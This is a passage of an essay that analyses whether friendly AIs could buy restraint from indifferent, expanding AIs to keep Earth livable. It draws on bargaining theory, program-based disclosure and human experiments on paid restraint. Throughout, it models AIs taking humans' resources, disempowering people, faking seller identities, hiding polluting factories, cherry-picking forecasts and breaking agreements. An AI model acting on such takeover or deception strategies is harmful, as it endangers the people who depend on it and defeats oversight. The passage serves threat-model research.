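For example, suppose taking everything yields 100 this year and 20 a year afterwards, while skimming yields 60 every year. The AI skims if δ is at least one half. The same condition holds when people can't leave, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI gets only one chance to take from people. They then produce just enough for their own needs unless the AI pays them in advance, which it does if it is patient enough. He concludes that the worst outcome happens only when people can't leave, nobody can punish the AI, and the AI doesn't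 care about the future.

Thompson assumes that the AI wants what people make. He argues that even an AI that was better at everything would leave digging for zinc to people, because it would have more valuable things to do. But people also take up land and sunlight. Suppose the AI could clear them away and build machines that brought in 70 a year. That raises s from 20 to 70, which is more than the 60 the AI gets by skimming. The left side of the condition is now at most 30 and the right side is still 40, so the AI takes everything no matter how patient it is.

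Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans and harms them only through side effects such as pollution. He suggests that people might bribe it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the more reason they would have to find a way to pay. That is true, but they may still be unable to pay.

### What the payer has to offer

Yudkowsky makes the same objection through his comparison with Bernard Arnault, the billionaire who won't give you $77. He imagines that you try to sell Arnault an Oreo for $77 instead. Arnault would buy it only if it were worth more than $77 to him and he couldn't get one for less elsewhere. A superintelligence could probably make anything humans sell, and make more of it from the same sunlight.

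People often answer this with the law of comparative advantage, but that law doesn't compare trading with taking. It is David Ricardo's finding that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, and each country wants 30 of each. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45. The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if Sylvania goes on existing, and it leaves out what Freedonia could gain by taking over Sylvania's land. Horses could still do some useful work after cars arrived, but many were sent to the glue factory because that work no longer covered the cost of their hay.

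Unlike humans, a friendly AI can offer an expanding AI more than that AI would lose by leaving Earth livable. The friendly AI owns energy, matter and working factories, which an expanding AI wants whatever its goals are.

Thompson's mechanisms also work again when a friendly AI takes the humans' place, because it makes things the sellers want and might be able to punish a thief. It could put some of its property under a rival seller's protection. It could also produce only for sellers that had already held back. If its factories ran much worse without its cooperation, a seller would gain more by trading with it than by stealing from it.

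### Where the price would fall

Suppose, then, that the sellers are willing to deal. They won't accept less than their reservation price s, and the buyers won't pay more than theirs, b. The mathematician John Nash proposed a way of predicting where between the two they will settle, which is at the price p that maximizes the product of their gains,

(b − p)(p − s).

If both sides value resources linearly, that price is halfway between the two limits, p = (b + s)/2.

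In the lowest cost estimate, the sellers lose a billionth of their wealth by holding back. They own 99% of everything, so s is about a billionth of all resources. If the friendly AIs would give up at most a thousandth of their own 1%, b is a hundred-thousandth of all resources. The halfway price is then about five millionths of all resources, which is 0.05% of what the friendly AIs own and around 5,000 times what restraint costs the sellers.

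So the cost of restraint sets only the lowest possible price. The actual price could depend mostly on how much the buyers care. If they would give up half their wealth for Earth, they would pay a quarter of their wealth under the same formula. They would therefore have a reason to hide how much they care, though that may be hard for an AI that everyone knows is friendly. They are also likely to be in more of a hurry, because the oceans keep warming while they negotiate, and in most theories of bargaining the more patient side gets the better deal. Nash's formula also treats the ten sellers as one, so it understates the price if each seller can hold out separately.

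### What the friendly AIs could afford

Together the sellers own 99 times as much as the buyers. If restraint costs every seller the same fraction of its wealth, compensating them all would take 99 times that fraction of the buyers' wealth. The table applies this to several of the losses calculated earlier.

| What each seller loses | Share of its wealth | Lowest total price, as a share of the buyers' wealth |
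|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's upper guess, with all sellers waiting together | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Sunlight through a single-layer gap that follows the Earth | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.14% |
| A month's delay, if sellers discount the future at 5% a year | 0.4% | 40% |
| A month's delay, if each seller charges as though it waited alone | 5.6% | 550% |

If the friendly AIs spent everything they have, they could compensate the sellers for a loss of about 1% of the sellers' wealth. Depending on the case, the price ranges from a negligible share of the friendly AIs' wealth to five and a half times all of it.

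That last figure is a little odd, because the ten sellers can't all fall behind one another. But a seller that doubts the others will wait will still ask to be compensated for falling behind. If all ten have this doubt, they ask for 56 million times as much as they would if they trusted one another, so the buyers would want a contract that takes effect only once everyone has signed. Paying just one seller to wait for a month would take 55% of the buyers' wealth and leave the other nine free to expand.

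How much wealth the friendly AIs would need depends on how much the sellers would lose through restraint. Buyers with 5.3% of all resources could compensate every seller even for the 5.6% loss. If sellers would really lose only a billionth of their resources, buyers with about a billionth of all resources could compensate them. A friendly AI could therefore be tiny compared with its rivals and still matter, provided that the sellers coordinate.

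The buyers' share of total wealth may also shrink while they wait for a deal. They presumably don't want to overheat the Earth themselves, so until then they would limit their own growth while the other AIs keep expanding. If industry doubles every year and the buyers stop growing for a year, their 1% becomes about 0.5%. To avoid this, they could put their own factories in space as early as possible.

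### Paying with later resources

The buyers can offer different kinds of resources from the ones the sellers give up. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), list some differences that would still give parties a reason to trade in a technologically mature society. Some might care more about our solar system than about distant galaxies, and some might want resources soon while others are happy to wait. They might also differ in which natural resources they prefer, or in how they feel about risk.

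A friendly AI that wants Earth to survive could pay in galaxies. With 20 billion galaxies within reach, the friendly AIs' 1% share is 200 million, while a billionth of the sellers' share is about 20. A seller that doesn't care where its resources are should be willing to accept a few dozen distant galaxies in return for leaving Earth livable.

But the sellers would have to keep Earth livable now in return for galaxies they couldn't reach for millions of years. A patient seller might accept that, as long as it believed the promise. Others would want energy, computers or factories straight away, and the friendly AIs have only 1% of those.

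Postponing the payment by a few years may not save the buyers anything. While industry doubles every year, one factory today can become 1,024 in ten years, so a seller that gives up a factory's worth of growth now will want about 1,024 factories if it has to wait ten years to be paid. That is the same share of a much larger economy. The buyers would gain by waiting if they had assets that were useless in the meantime, such as claims to places nobody can reach yet. They might also gain if growth were about to slow, because after that the debt would no longer have to double every year.

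Technology might be the best payment, because the friendly AIs could give the same design to all ten sellers for little more than the cost of giving it to one. A seller that loses a month out of a year can make it up by growing about 9% faster during the other eleven. If the friendly AIs had invented a factory that copies itself that much faster, they could compensate every seller in full, even for the loss they couldn't afford to cover in cash. But sharing the design would give up their technological lead, and they may not have a lead to begin with, since a side with 1% of the world's resources probably does less research than its rivals. Faster factories would also use up the Earth's heat allowance sooner unless the sellers ran them in space.

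### Would the friendly AIs want to pay?

So far we have assumed that the buyers would be willing to spend what they can afford. David Matolcsi makes the most specific offer of this kind in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He proposes that if humanity builds friendly AI and settles a large part of the universe, it should run simulations of worlds like ours in which a hostile AI takes over. Any AI that leaves the simulated humans alone would get ten planets in the real universe. A hostile AI that really had taken over couldn't be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations, so it might spare the people around it in the hope of a reward. If it only counts planets, it risks one planet to gain ten, so the bet is worth taking if it thinks the chance of being in a simulation is above one in eleven.

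Matolcsi would pay ten planets for leaving people alone and up to ten more for improvements to Earth. He would pay only two for permanently leaving some humans alive and free, or for keeping everyone as uploads.

A friendly AI living alongside the sellers wouldn't need the simulations, but it would need to pay more. Ten planets is a generous price for one planet but far too little for a delay, because patient sellers would lose about a quarter of a galaxy, or some 25 billion stars, by waiting a month. Matolcsi also mentions spending a billionth of humanity's future resources on such payments. That is about 20 galaxies, which would easily cover the loss.

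He admits that his offer is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, someone who wants as much well-being in the universe as possible, wherever it is and whoever has it. Ten planets could support more happy people than one can. Similarly, an AI that wants to maximize happiness in general would keep its 20 galaxies, fill them with happy beings and give up the Earth. The buyers in this proposal have to care about the people who are already here, and an AI could be very kind without caring about them in particular.

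Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher whose comments Matolcsi quotes, goes further. He guesses that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, so a successful humanity would rather keep its resources together than spend some on rescuing others. Matolcsi answers that not everyone has to agree, because those who want to pay can use their own resources. That seems right for the illustrative cast too. In the cheapest case, one of the three friendly AIs could pay the sellers' minimum alone, with less than a millionth of what it owns.

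How much an AI would pay also depends on whether its other wants can be fully satisfied. Suppose a friendly AI has linear returns, so that its satisfaction is x + V, where x is the number of galaxies it owns and V is what a living Earth is worth to it, measured in galaxies. It will pay any price below V and refuse any price above it, no matter how wealthy it is. If V is one galaxy, it will turn down a price of 20 galaxies even if it owns 200 million.

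Now suppose that its returns diminish, and its satisfaction is ln(x) + V, where ln is the natural logarithm. Giving up a small fraction of its wealth lowers ln(x) by about that fraction, so it will pay up to about a fraction V of everything it owns, and this amount grows as it gets richer. If V = 0.001 and it owns 200 million galaxies, it would give up to about 200,000 of them.

We might hope that slight caring would be enough in either case. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that AIs trained on human writing may end up valuing people at least a little, much as we probably wouldn't let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took very few resources. One reader replied that this balance is fragile, because people die out sooner or later if the AI values them even slightly less than the other things it could do with the same resources. The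 reader is right about a buyer with linear returns, which would spend everything on whatever gives it the most value per unit of resources.

Writing for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill see billionaires' giving as weak evidence that people don't become much more altruistic as they get richer. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away roughly $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect very rich agents to spend most of their resources on whatever they never get enough of, which might be altruistic but could just as well be owning more galaxies than a rival. Still, 6% of income would be more than enough in the cases where keeping Earth livable is cheap.

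They are also doubtful about trade between agents with linear returns. If neither side discounts the future and both want as many resources as they can get, every galaxy one side gains is lost to the other, and they may have little to offer each other. That would be a serious problem if the friendly AIs wanted half the universe, but they want one planet, which the sellers value at next to nothing beyond the delay that sparing it would cause. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a millionaire who is determined to own every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait on it. He owns only a small fraction of the world's wealth, yet he gets most of the coins because hardly anyone else wants them as much. A few collectors refuse to sell for sentimental reasons. The friendly AIs are in much the same position, except that the millionaire benefits from each coin he buys, while a single large seller's refusal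 could mean that the restraint bought from the others isn't enough to keep Earth livable.

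## Would cheap negotiation among machines be enough?

Many human bargains fail because negotiating them would take too much time and too many lawyers and meetings. AIs could do without most of this, but negotiation is only one kind of transaction cost. The parties also have to find each other, check that promises are kept and enforce them.

In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents could do much of this work at very low cost. By agents they mean software that shops, applies for jobs or negotiates rent on somebody's behalf. They explicitly exclude superintelligence, so their argument may not apply to AIs that run whole industries.

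Agents should help most with negotiation, because they are limited only by computing power and not, like people, by time and attention. They can hold many talks at once and start them early. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental. The thirteen AIs in the illustrative cast form 78 pairs, and if industry doubles every year, it grows by 6% for every month they spend talking, so finishing within the hour would help. But an agent that doesn't mind waiting also has less reason to settle.

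Thirteen large AIs that already trade with each other should have no trouble finding each other, provided they really are thirteen separate AIs. Shahidi and colleagues warn that one party can set up many false identities, which get harder to detect once agents do most of the trading. An expanding AI could present each of its factories as a separate seller and ask the buyers to pay every one.

Checking and enforcement would probably stay expensive. An agent can monitor sensor data continuously, but the owner of a hidden furnace won't provide any. The agent can also put a payment in escrow, where a neutral party holds the money until the seller delivers, but withholding the money doesn't shut down the furnace. Shahidi and colleagues do expect agents to make contracts cheaper to enforce, but in markets that already have courts, regulators and platforms that can ban cheaters.

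They also warn that cheap transactions can make a market work worse. When AI writes tailored job applications for next to nothing, employers receive so many that it is harder to pick the right person. Firms may respond to clever shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists once predicted that the internet would eliminate price differences, but it largely didn't. An expanding AI could similarly offer a contract so long that nobody finds the loopholes.

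An agent can also fail the people it represents, because they can't spell out everything they want and it may misunderstand what they do say. Shahidi and colleagues expect representing someone to get harder the more things that person cares about. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while the buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the neighbourhood and much else. In the Earth deal, the sellers just want resources, while the friendly AIs are buying on behalf of eight billion people and have to get the temperature, rain, oxygen, daylight and soil right. A mistake in the contract is therefore more likely to hurt the buyers.

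### A price on every street

Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, gives a more hopeful account in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them all day. If a child on your street has asthma, her family's agent quotes diesel trucks a high price for driving past, and each truck's agent decides whether to pay or take another route. If a factory wants to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents can instantly band together and name a single price.

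The truck pays because the residents have a right to clean air and a court would uphold it. Krier accepts both conditions. He writes that society has to choose who starts with which rights, and that this choice can change the outcome as well as who gets rich. For example, a poor farmer may sell the right to pollute his land because he needs cash. Krier also thinks that small contracts could rely on escrow and reputation, but that a state has to back the whole system.

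He doesn't want agents to bargain over catastrophes. He argues that someone who plans to release a pathogen won't accept a fee not to, and that the state should forbid anything that could destroy civilization. That ban would seem to cover overheating the Earth. But unlike a terrorist, the expanding AIs don't want anyone to die, and they would lose nothing they care about by taking the money. Paying them makes sense as a fallback if no state is strong enough to enforce the ban.

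Krier also discusses an objection, which he credits to the economist Daron Acemoglu, that whoever holds political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later, because nobody above them can enforce the promise. Krier answers that public prices would make theft more visible and automated audits would make corruption harder to hide. That might restrain a government that fears exposure, but it would do little against an AI that everyone already knows is indifferent to humans.

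One reader of the essay pointed out that some transaction costs are useful. Employers can tell that you want a job if applying takes an evening, but not if it takes a second. Similarly, an expanding AI could claim without any effort that a month's delay would ruin it, and the friendly AIs would have to decide whether to believe it.

### What each side keeps to itself

Faster talks don't remove the temptation to exaggerate, which can prevent mutually beneficial deals under any bargaining rules. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved this in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* for one buyer and one seller, each of whom knows their own reservation price but only the range in which the other's lies. Either can refuse to trade. If the two ranges overlap, no procedure can make them trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does, unless an outsider adds money. Figueroa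 (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, describes such private information as a fundamental transaction cost in Coase's tradition.

Suppose restraint is worth v to the friendly AI and costs the seller a smaller amount, c. If the rules set the seller's payment at v, the seller has no reason to exaggerate c, because any claim below v brings the same payment and any claim above v loses the sale. Likewise, the buyer has no reason to understate v if it pays c. But then the seller receives v and the buyer pays only c, so somebody has to make up the difference, v − c, which is the entire gain from the trade.

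Suppose v and c are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the two sides traded whenever v was higher than c, they would gain 1/6 on average, counting cases without a trade as zero. The outside subsidy would also have to average 1/6. The friendly AIs are unlikely to find an outsider to pay it, since anyone willing to spend money on Earth is presumably a buyer already.

Without a subsidy, even the best possible procedure leads to a trade only when v exceeds c by at least 0.25. In one simple game that achieves this, both sides name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If v is 0.8 and c is 0.4, the seller asks for 0.52, the buyer offers 0.62, and they trade at 0.57. If v is only 0.6, the buyer offers 0.48 and the deal fails, although both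 would have gained from a price of 0.5.

To find out how much this loses, let x be the gain v − c. Its probability density is 1 − x for gains between 0 and 1. Trading only when x is at least a quarter gives an average gain of

∫ x(1 − x) dx, from ¼ to 1, = 9/64,

which is 27/32 of the ideal 1/6, or 84%.

A trade would benefit both sides half the time, but they trade only 9/32 of the time, so 44% of the worthwhile deals fail. These are the deals with the least to gain, so only 16% of the possible gains are lost. People on Earth would care more about the 44%, because they die if the deal fails, however little the friendly AI would have gained from it.

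### When one price is enough

The theorem applies only if the ranges overlap. If the least the buyer might be willing to pay is more than the most that restraint might cost the seller, both will accept any fixed price between the two.

Suppose everyone knows that restraint would cost the sellers, taken together, between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁷ of all resources, and that the friendly AIs would pay at least 10⁻⁵, a thousandth of their 1%. Then both sides gain from a price of 10⁻⁶ whatever their exact limits are, so neither has to reveal its limit. If sparing Earth takes as few resources as Greenblatt guesses, a deal between one buyer and one seller would fall well outside the theorem.

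Impatience could make the ranges overlap again. All the AIs can calculate how much sunlight reaches the Earth, but they can't easily see how heavily a rival discounts the future. If the sellers discount it at 5% a year, a month's delay loses them about 0.4% of the value of everything they own, which is far more than 10⁻⁵ of all resources. When sellers might be this impatient, no procedure works every time, but the theorem doesn't establish how often one will fail. If there is only a 1% chance that the sellers are so impatient, a fixed price of 10⁻⁶ still works 99% of the time.

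The outcome also depends on who sets the price. Suppose the buyers value a livable Earth at v and can make one final offer, and the sellers' cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and C. An offer of p, up to C, succeeds with probability p/C and, if accepted, gains the buyers v − p. Their best offer is v/2 if v is less than 2C, and otherwise C, which is sure to succeed. Buyers who value Earth at a hundred times C would therefore offer C, because offering less would save them little and risk a refusal.

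If the sellers can make a final take-it-or-leave-it demand, they might risk a refusal to get a higher price. Suppose sparing Earth costs them almost nothing, and they believe the most the buyers would pay is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1% to 50% of the buyers' wealth. The sellers' expected gain is highest if they demand 25%, which the buyers will refuse about half the time. So when Earth costs little to spare, it is safest if the buyers name the price or both sides accept a rule that sets it.

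Adding traders often makes ordinary markets more efficient. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a long line of work showing that trade approaches full efficiency as buyers and sellers become numerous. But those buyers each get their own goods, while the friendly AIs would all share one Earth, so each may hope that the others will pay to keep it livable.

### Promises that pay to break

Even if nobody had secrets, a bargain could fail because each party gains by breaking it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) makes this argument about companies that replace their workers with AI. A company that automates a job saves on wages, but the worker then has less to spend, which hurts every company in the market.

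Suppose there are ten companies, and automating a job saves a company $60 but destroys $100 of spending, with the loss shared equally among the ten. The company that automates saves $60 and loses $10 of sales, so it gains $50 whatever the others do. But if every company automates one job, each saves $60 and loses $100, leaving it $40 worse off than if none had automated, and they can all see this in advance.

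If automating a job saves a company s but eliminates ℓ of spending that N companies would have shared equally, each company automates when s is greater than ℓ/N. As a group, they would do better not to automate when s is less than ℓ. More competition makes the problem worse because each company bears a smaller share of the loss it causes.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that bargaining would fail even if the companies understood one another and talking cost nothing. Each would promise to hold back and then automate anyway, because rivals can't see how far a company has automated until it has spent the money and won't reverse course. They propose taxing each automated job by the amount of harm it does to the other companies. In the example, the tax is $90, which turns a company's $50 gain from automating a job into a $40 loss.

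They say the basic obstacle is incentives, not transaction costs, but this partly depends on what counts as a transaction cost, and Coase included inspection. If the ten companies could inspect each other and enforce a contract that took effect only when all ten had signed, each would gain $40 by signing. Their argument is convincing about cheap talk, but it doesn't rule out a bargain when checking and enforcement are cheap.

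Their model also differs from the Earth problem in who suffers the damage. The companies are ruining their own market, so they have a reason to want restraint. The expanding AIs lose nothing when people die, so their ℓ is zero, and all ten would choose to expand even if they acted together. They would need money from an outsider to choose restraint, a case Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't consider. Paying an AI for each unit of restraint would affect its choice much as the tax does, since either way it loses money by expanding. But a tax brings in revenue, while the friendly AIs would have to fund the payments themselves, and they can't demand the other AIs' records as a tax office can.

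AIs would still be tempted to cheat. If industry doubles every year, a seller that secretly keeps growing during a month when the others pause gains about half a percent of all resources, and a payment of a billionth of its wealth won't stop it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find a similar race when they assume that AI raises output as well as cutting costs. Each company automates further to take customers from its rivals, and the gains cancel out because they all do it.

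The low price for Earth therefore depends on the agreement being binding. If money alone had to keep the other AIs from breaking it, the buyers would need about five times everything they own.

### Opening the books

AIs might be able to prove what a deal is worth to them by letting the other side inspect their code. Sometimes being able to prove it is enough to make them reveal it, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose each seller can prove what restraint would cost it. The seller with the highest cost does so first, because it wants a higher price. Buyers then assume that any seller that stays silent has a lower cost, so the seller with the next highest cost proves its cost too, and so on down the line.

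*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a case where negotiation fails. One country offers another a share of disputed territory without knowing whether the other's army is weak or strong. A strong country could let in inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point, and the first country would then attack there. So the strong country keeps the inspectors out, the first country offers too little, and they go to war. Similarly, an AI that opened its code to prove how patient it was might also show its rivals how to break into its factories. This risk is greater for the AIs that care about humans, since they are weaker.

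DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each party bargain through a program that discloses its secrets only to programs that will disclose theirs and keep to the agreed plan. A party whose program doesn't qualify learns nothing, and the others punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can achieve any feasible outcome that leaves every party at least as well off as it would be under the worst punishment the others could impose. These outcomes include the efficient trades that Myerson and Satterthwaite showed to be impossible. The programs make those trades possible because nobody can lie, so the parties no longer need to reward honesty.

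The earliest programs of this type cooperated only when the other side's code matched their own exactly, so they would be of little use to AIs that write their programs separately. Caspar Oesterheld later designed programs that run each other to see what the other would do, and DiGiovanni and Clifton extend his approach to parties with secrets. Two programs could simulate each other forever, so each sometimes cooperates without running the other, and a shared random signal makes them do this together. Cooperating without checking leaves them slightly open to exploitation. To protect other secrets, the AIs could put copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies read each other's code and report only what the programs allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box erases its contents.

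The proof shows that an efficient bargain is possible, but not which one the parties will choose, and some efficient bargains are terrible for the buyers. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases in which the side that sets the terms would leave the other side with no gain if it had full information about that side. A friendly AI that proved it would give up half its wealth for Earth could expect sellers to charge nearly that much. It would do better to agree on a formula first, such as a price halfway between the most it would pay and the least the seller would accept, and disclose its limit only to sellers whose programs have accepted the formula.

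DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no present AI system or human institution is transparent enough for this. An AI would have to show that the code it disclosed is the code that controls its factories. Separately trained neural networks may also be unable to read each other's commitments unless their developers planned for it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) says that revealing source code or strategies may be impractical. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports that language-model agents that can read each other's programs have so far both cooperated and deceived.

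Even genuine evidence can mislead if the person presenting it chooses what to show. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study someone who runs one test in public and can then run more in private, showing only the results they like. The public test becomes less persuasive if the other side is unsure enough about how many extra tests there could be and the tester would benefit from hiding some results. An expanding AI could run a thousand forecasts of its growth and show the buyers only the ones in which a month's delay is ruinous.

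## What have experiments with paid restraint shown?

Researchers have tested bargains like this one with students, forest owners and AI agents. Most of the deals went through, and payment led to restraint, but nearly always with someone making sure both sides kept their word.

### Students with a chart

Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer ran the best-known test in 1982. The law professor McAdams (1998) describes it in a review of such experiments. Two students, A and B, sat in a room with a chart of seven numbers, each listed with a payment for A and a payment for B. A coin flip made one student the controller, who could choose any number, and the experimenters then paid both students the amounts listed for it.

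| Number chosen | A receives | B receives | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $12 | $12 |
| 1 | $4 | $10 | $14 |
| 2 | $6 | $6 | $12 |
| 3 | $8 | $4 | $12 |
| 4 | $9 | $2 | $11 |
| 5 | $10 | $1 | $11 |
| 6 | $11 | $0 | $11 |

Suppose A wins the flip. Without a deal, A picks number 6 and earns $11, and B gets nothing. Number 1 pays $14 in total, $4 to A and $10 to B, so A will want at least $7 from B to choose it. B would pay up to $10. The students could sign a form that moved money from one to the other, and the experimenters paid them accordingly. A stands for an expanding AI that can do as it likes, and B for a friendly AI that has to buy a better outcome.

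In Hoffman and Spitzer's experiment, 23 of 24 pairs chose number 1. There was no comparison group that couldn't pay, so this doesn't prove that payment caused the result. Harrison and McKee ran a very similar experiment in 1985 that included such a group. None of the 12 decisions made without side payments reached the best joint outcome, compared with 15 of the 17 made with them.

Keeping payoffs private did little harm. When each student saw only their own, 19 of 20 pairs still found the best number. The students could tell each other what they stood to earn, and presumably most told the truth, but an expanding AI might not.

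Larger groups did well too. Hoffman and Spitzer (1986), in *Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups*, tested groups of up to twenty people. McAdams reports that 93% of 445 decisions were efficient, including 98% of those by groups of ten and twenty. That is encouraging for a deal among thirteen AIs, but a 1982 result is less so. Some groups of three had two controllers who each chose a number, the lower number took effect, and nobody could see the others' payoffs. Only 9 of these 15 groups reached the best outcome. Their setup is more like the Earth problem, because one large seller may be able to overheat the planet whatever the others choose. But with so few groups, the true rate could be anywhere from a third to five sixths, and in the 1986 experiments nearly every arrangement, with one controller or several, reached at least 90%.

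The students were also surprisingly generous. Over half of the 114 bargains in 1982 ended within a dollar of an even split. With A in control, an even split gave each student $7, although A could have taken $11 without asking anyone. In a later round, the experimenters had some students win the controller's position in a game and told them they had earned it. Near-even splits then fell to 32%, compared with 61% when the experimenters said nothing about earning it. Harrison and McKee found that generous splits fell from 9 in 15 to 1 in 9 when the gain from a deal rose from $1 to $2. If an extra dollar makes students bargain this much harder, AIs bargaining over factories probably won't accept an even split out of kindness.

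Bargaining went worse when there was more to settle. In 1988, Schwab had students negotiate 108 labour contracts covering wages, holidays, noise and the firm's right to move work elsewhere. Each side knew only its own preferences, and could describe them but not show the other side the sheet listing them. Every contract had the efficient noise clause, but only 65% had the efficient clause on moving work, and 31% included enough holiday. Only 20% captured every available gain. The students were working for grades, not money, so they may not have tried very hard. Still, a contract to keep Earth livable would need far more than four terms.

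McAdams objects more broadly that all these students had been invited to bargain. A person who lives next to a smelly dog kennel may never think of offering the owner money, and a hard bargainer may pretend not to want a meeting. AIs would probably think of offering money, but an expanding AI could refuse to talk.

The friendly AIs also have no enforceable right to a cool Earth. *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) tested whether people need clear property rights to bargain well, and found that these rights had only a limited effect on efficiency. This suggests the friendly AIs could still bargain well if the experiment's other conditions held. But the experiment removed only property rights, and the friendly AIs may also lack enforceable contracts.

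A deal among three or more parties may also fail because some of them can do better by leaving it. Suppose any two of three players can get $10 together, and all three together can get $12. However they divide the $12, some pair gets $8 or less and would rather leave and take the $10. Economists say this game has an empty core, meaning that no division is safe from defectors. *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem* reports that whether a game had a core made an important difference to how people bargained. Hoffman and Spitzer's high success rates may not carry over to thirteen AIs, then, if a few of them could profit from a separate deal.

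### Forest owners in Uganda

Laboratory participants had to hold back for an afternoon at most, but a conservation charity in western Uganda paid forest owners to do so for two years. From 2011 to 2013, it offered them about $28 per hectare a year to stop clearing trees. Researchers chose 60 villages at random to receive the offer and compared them with 61 that didn't receive it. Owners who signed had to enrol all their primary forest. The charity sent monitors to check on them and paid in cash at the end of each year. The payment came to about $56 a year for an average owner, or 5% of average household income.

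After about a year and a half, the unpaid villages had lost 9.1% of their tree cover and the paid villages 4.2%, according to the World Bank's *Evaluating the permanence of forest conservation following the end of payments* (2018). Only 32% of eligible owners in the paid villages had signed up. The payments don't seem to have gone mainly to owners who never meant to cut trees, a common worry about such schemes because the buyer then pays for conservation it would have got for free. The programme cut tree loss by more than half, so unless owners who didn't sign up also cut fewer trees, the third who did would otherwise have done at least half of the clearing.

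The owners don't seem to have cut trees elsewhere instead. *Cash for Carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2016) reports no evidence that cutting shifted to nearby land, and the World Bank's follow-up found none within the villages either. But many of the trees go to timber and charcoal dealers who supply a national market. Those dealers could have bought from another district, and the satellite images wouldn't have shown this because they covered only the study area. Someone paying for restraint in Critch's production web would also have trouble telling whether the damage had moved out of view.

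When the payments stopped, the owners resumed clearing, but they didn't rush to catch up on the trees they had spared. Over the next few years, the formerly paid villages lost trees at 7.4% a year, against 8.3% in the others. By the end of 2016, tree cover had fallen by 37.4% in the paid villages and by 46.6% in the unpaid ones. *Payment for environmental services to reduce deforestation*, which followed 268 owners from the same area, also found that the effect on clearing had vanished four years after the programme ended, although the earlier gains remained. *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior* (2023) tested whether paying people destroys their willingness to protect nature for free, and found no such damage in the long term.

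So the charity had bought a delay. A delay is worth having for carbon emissions, and the World Bank puts the benefits at about 15 times the cost if owners never catch up on the clearing they put off. Delaying Earth's ruin would be worth much less to the people living there, unless the temptation to ruin it passes in the meantime. It might pass, because Earth's surface is most useful to the expanding AIs early on, before most of their industry is in space, whereas a cleared hectare in Uganda stays useful for farming year after year. Payments through those early years might do more lasting good than the Ugandan payments did, though the friendly AIs would have to keep paying any seller that still wanted the planet's rock or water.

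Unlike a forest or the farmer's wheat, a livable Earth can't be saved bit by bit. If AIs with a third of the industry on Earth stopped growing while the rest kept doubling every year, this would delay the planet's overheating by only about seven months. Nobody can quickly grow a forest to be paid for not felling it, but some chemical plants appear to have made extra HFC-23, a greenhouse gas, to earn money by destroying it.

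### A polluter and a payer who learn

Forest owners know roughly what a tree is worth to them, but AIs in a fast-changing economy may not know what restraint would cost or how much damage each new factory does. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) examines whether Coase's theorem still holds under this uncertainty. The paper gives a mathematical proof, not an experiment, but it deals directly with a polluter and a payer.

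The running example is an upstream firm whose pollution harms a firm downstream. If producing less costs the upstream firm $8 and saves the downstream firm $16, the two firms together gain $8.

In the learning version, neither firm knows these numbers. In every round, the upstream firm picks an action and sees roughly what it earned, and the downstream firm sees its own result. Scheid and colleagues measure regret, which here is the total the two firms have lost by not always taking the best joint action. If the firms can't pay each other and the upstream firm learns to maximize its own profit, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, by $8 a round in the example. If the downstream firm can offer to pay the upstream firm for taking a particular action, it can use a strategy that shrinks the average regret per round towards zero. This works with any learning method the upstream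 firm uses, as long as that method's own average regret also shrinks to zero and some mild assumptions hold.

*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes later work that extends this to changing environments. It also describes separate models in which a mediator uses payments to steer a large population of learners.

This would be hard to apply to Earth because the payer has to learn by making mistakes. Suppose the lowest price the polluter will accept is somewhere between 0 and 1, and the payer halves the remaining range with each offer. Ten offers would find the price to within a thousandth, but the polluter would refuse five of them on average. Along a river, each refusal means another dirty season. If each round took a year and industry kept doubling, five refusals would use up most of the six years before waste heat reached the 0.7 K cap. The friendly AIs therefore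 have another reason to start with a generous offer.

### Language models that sign contracts

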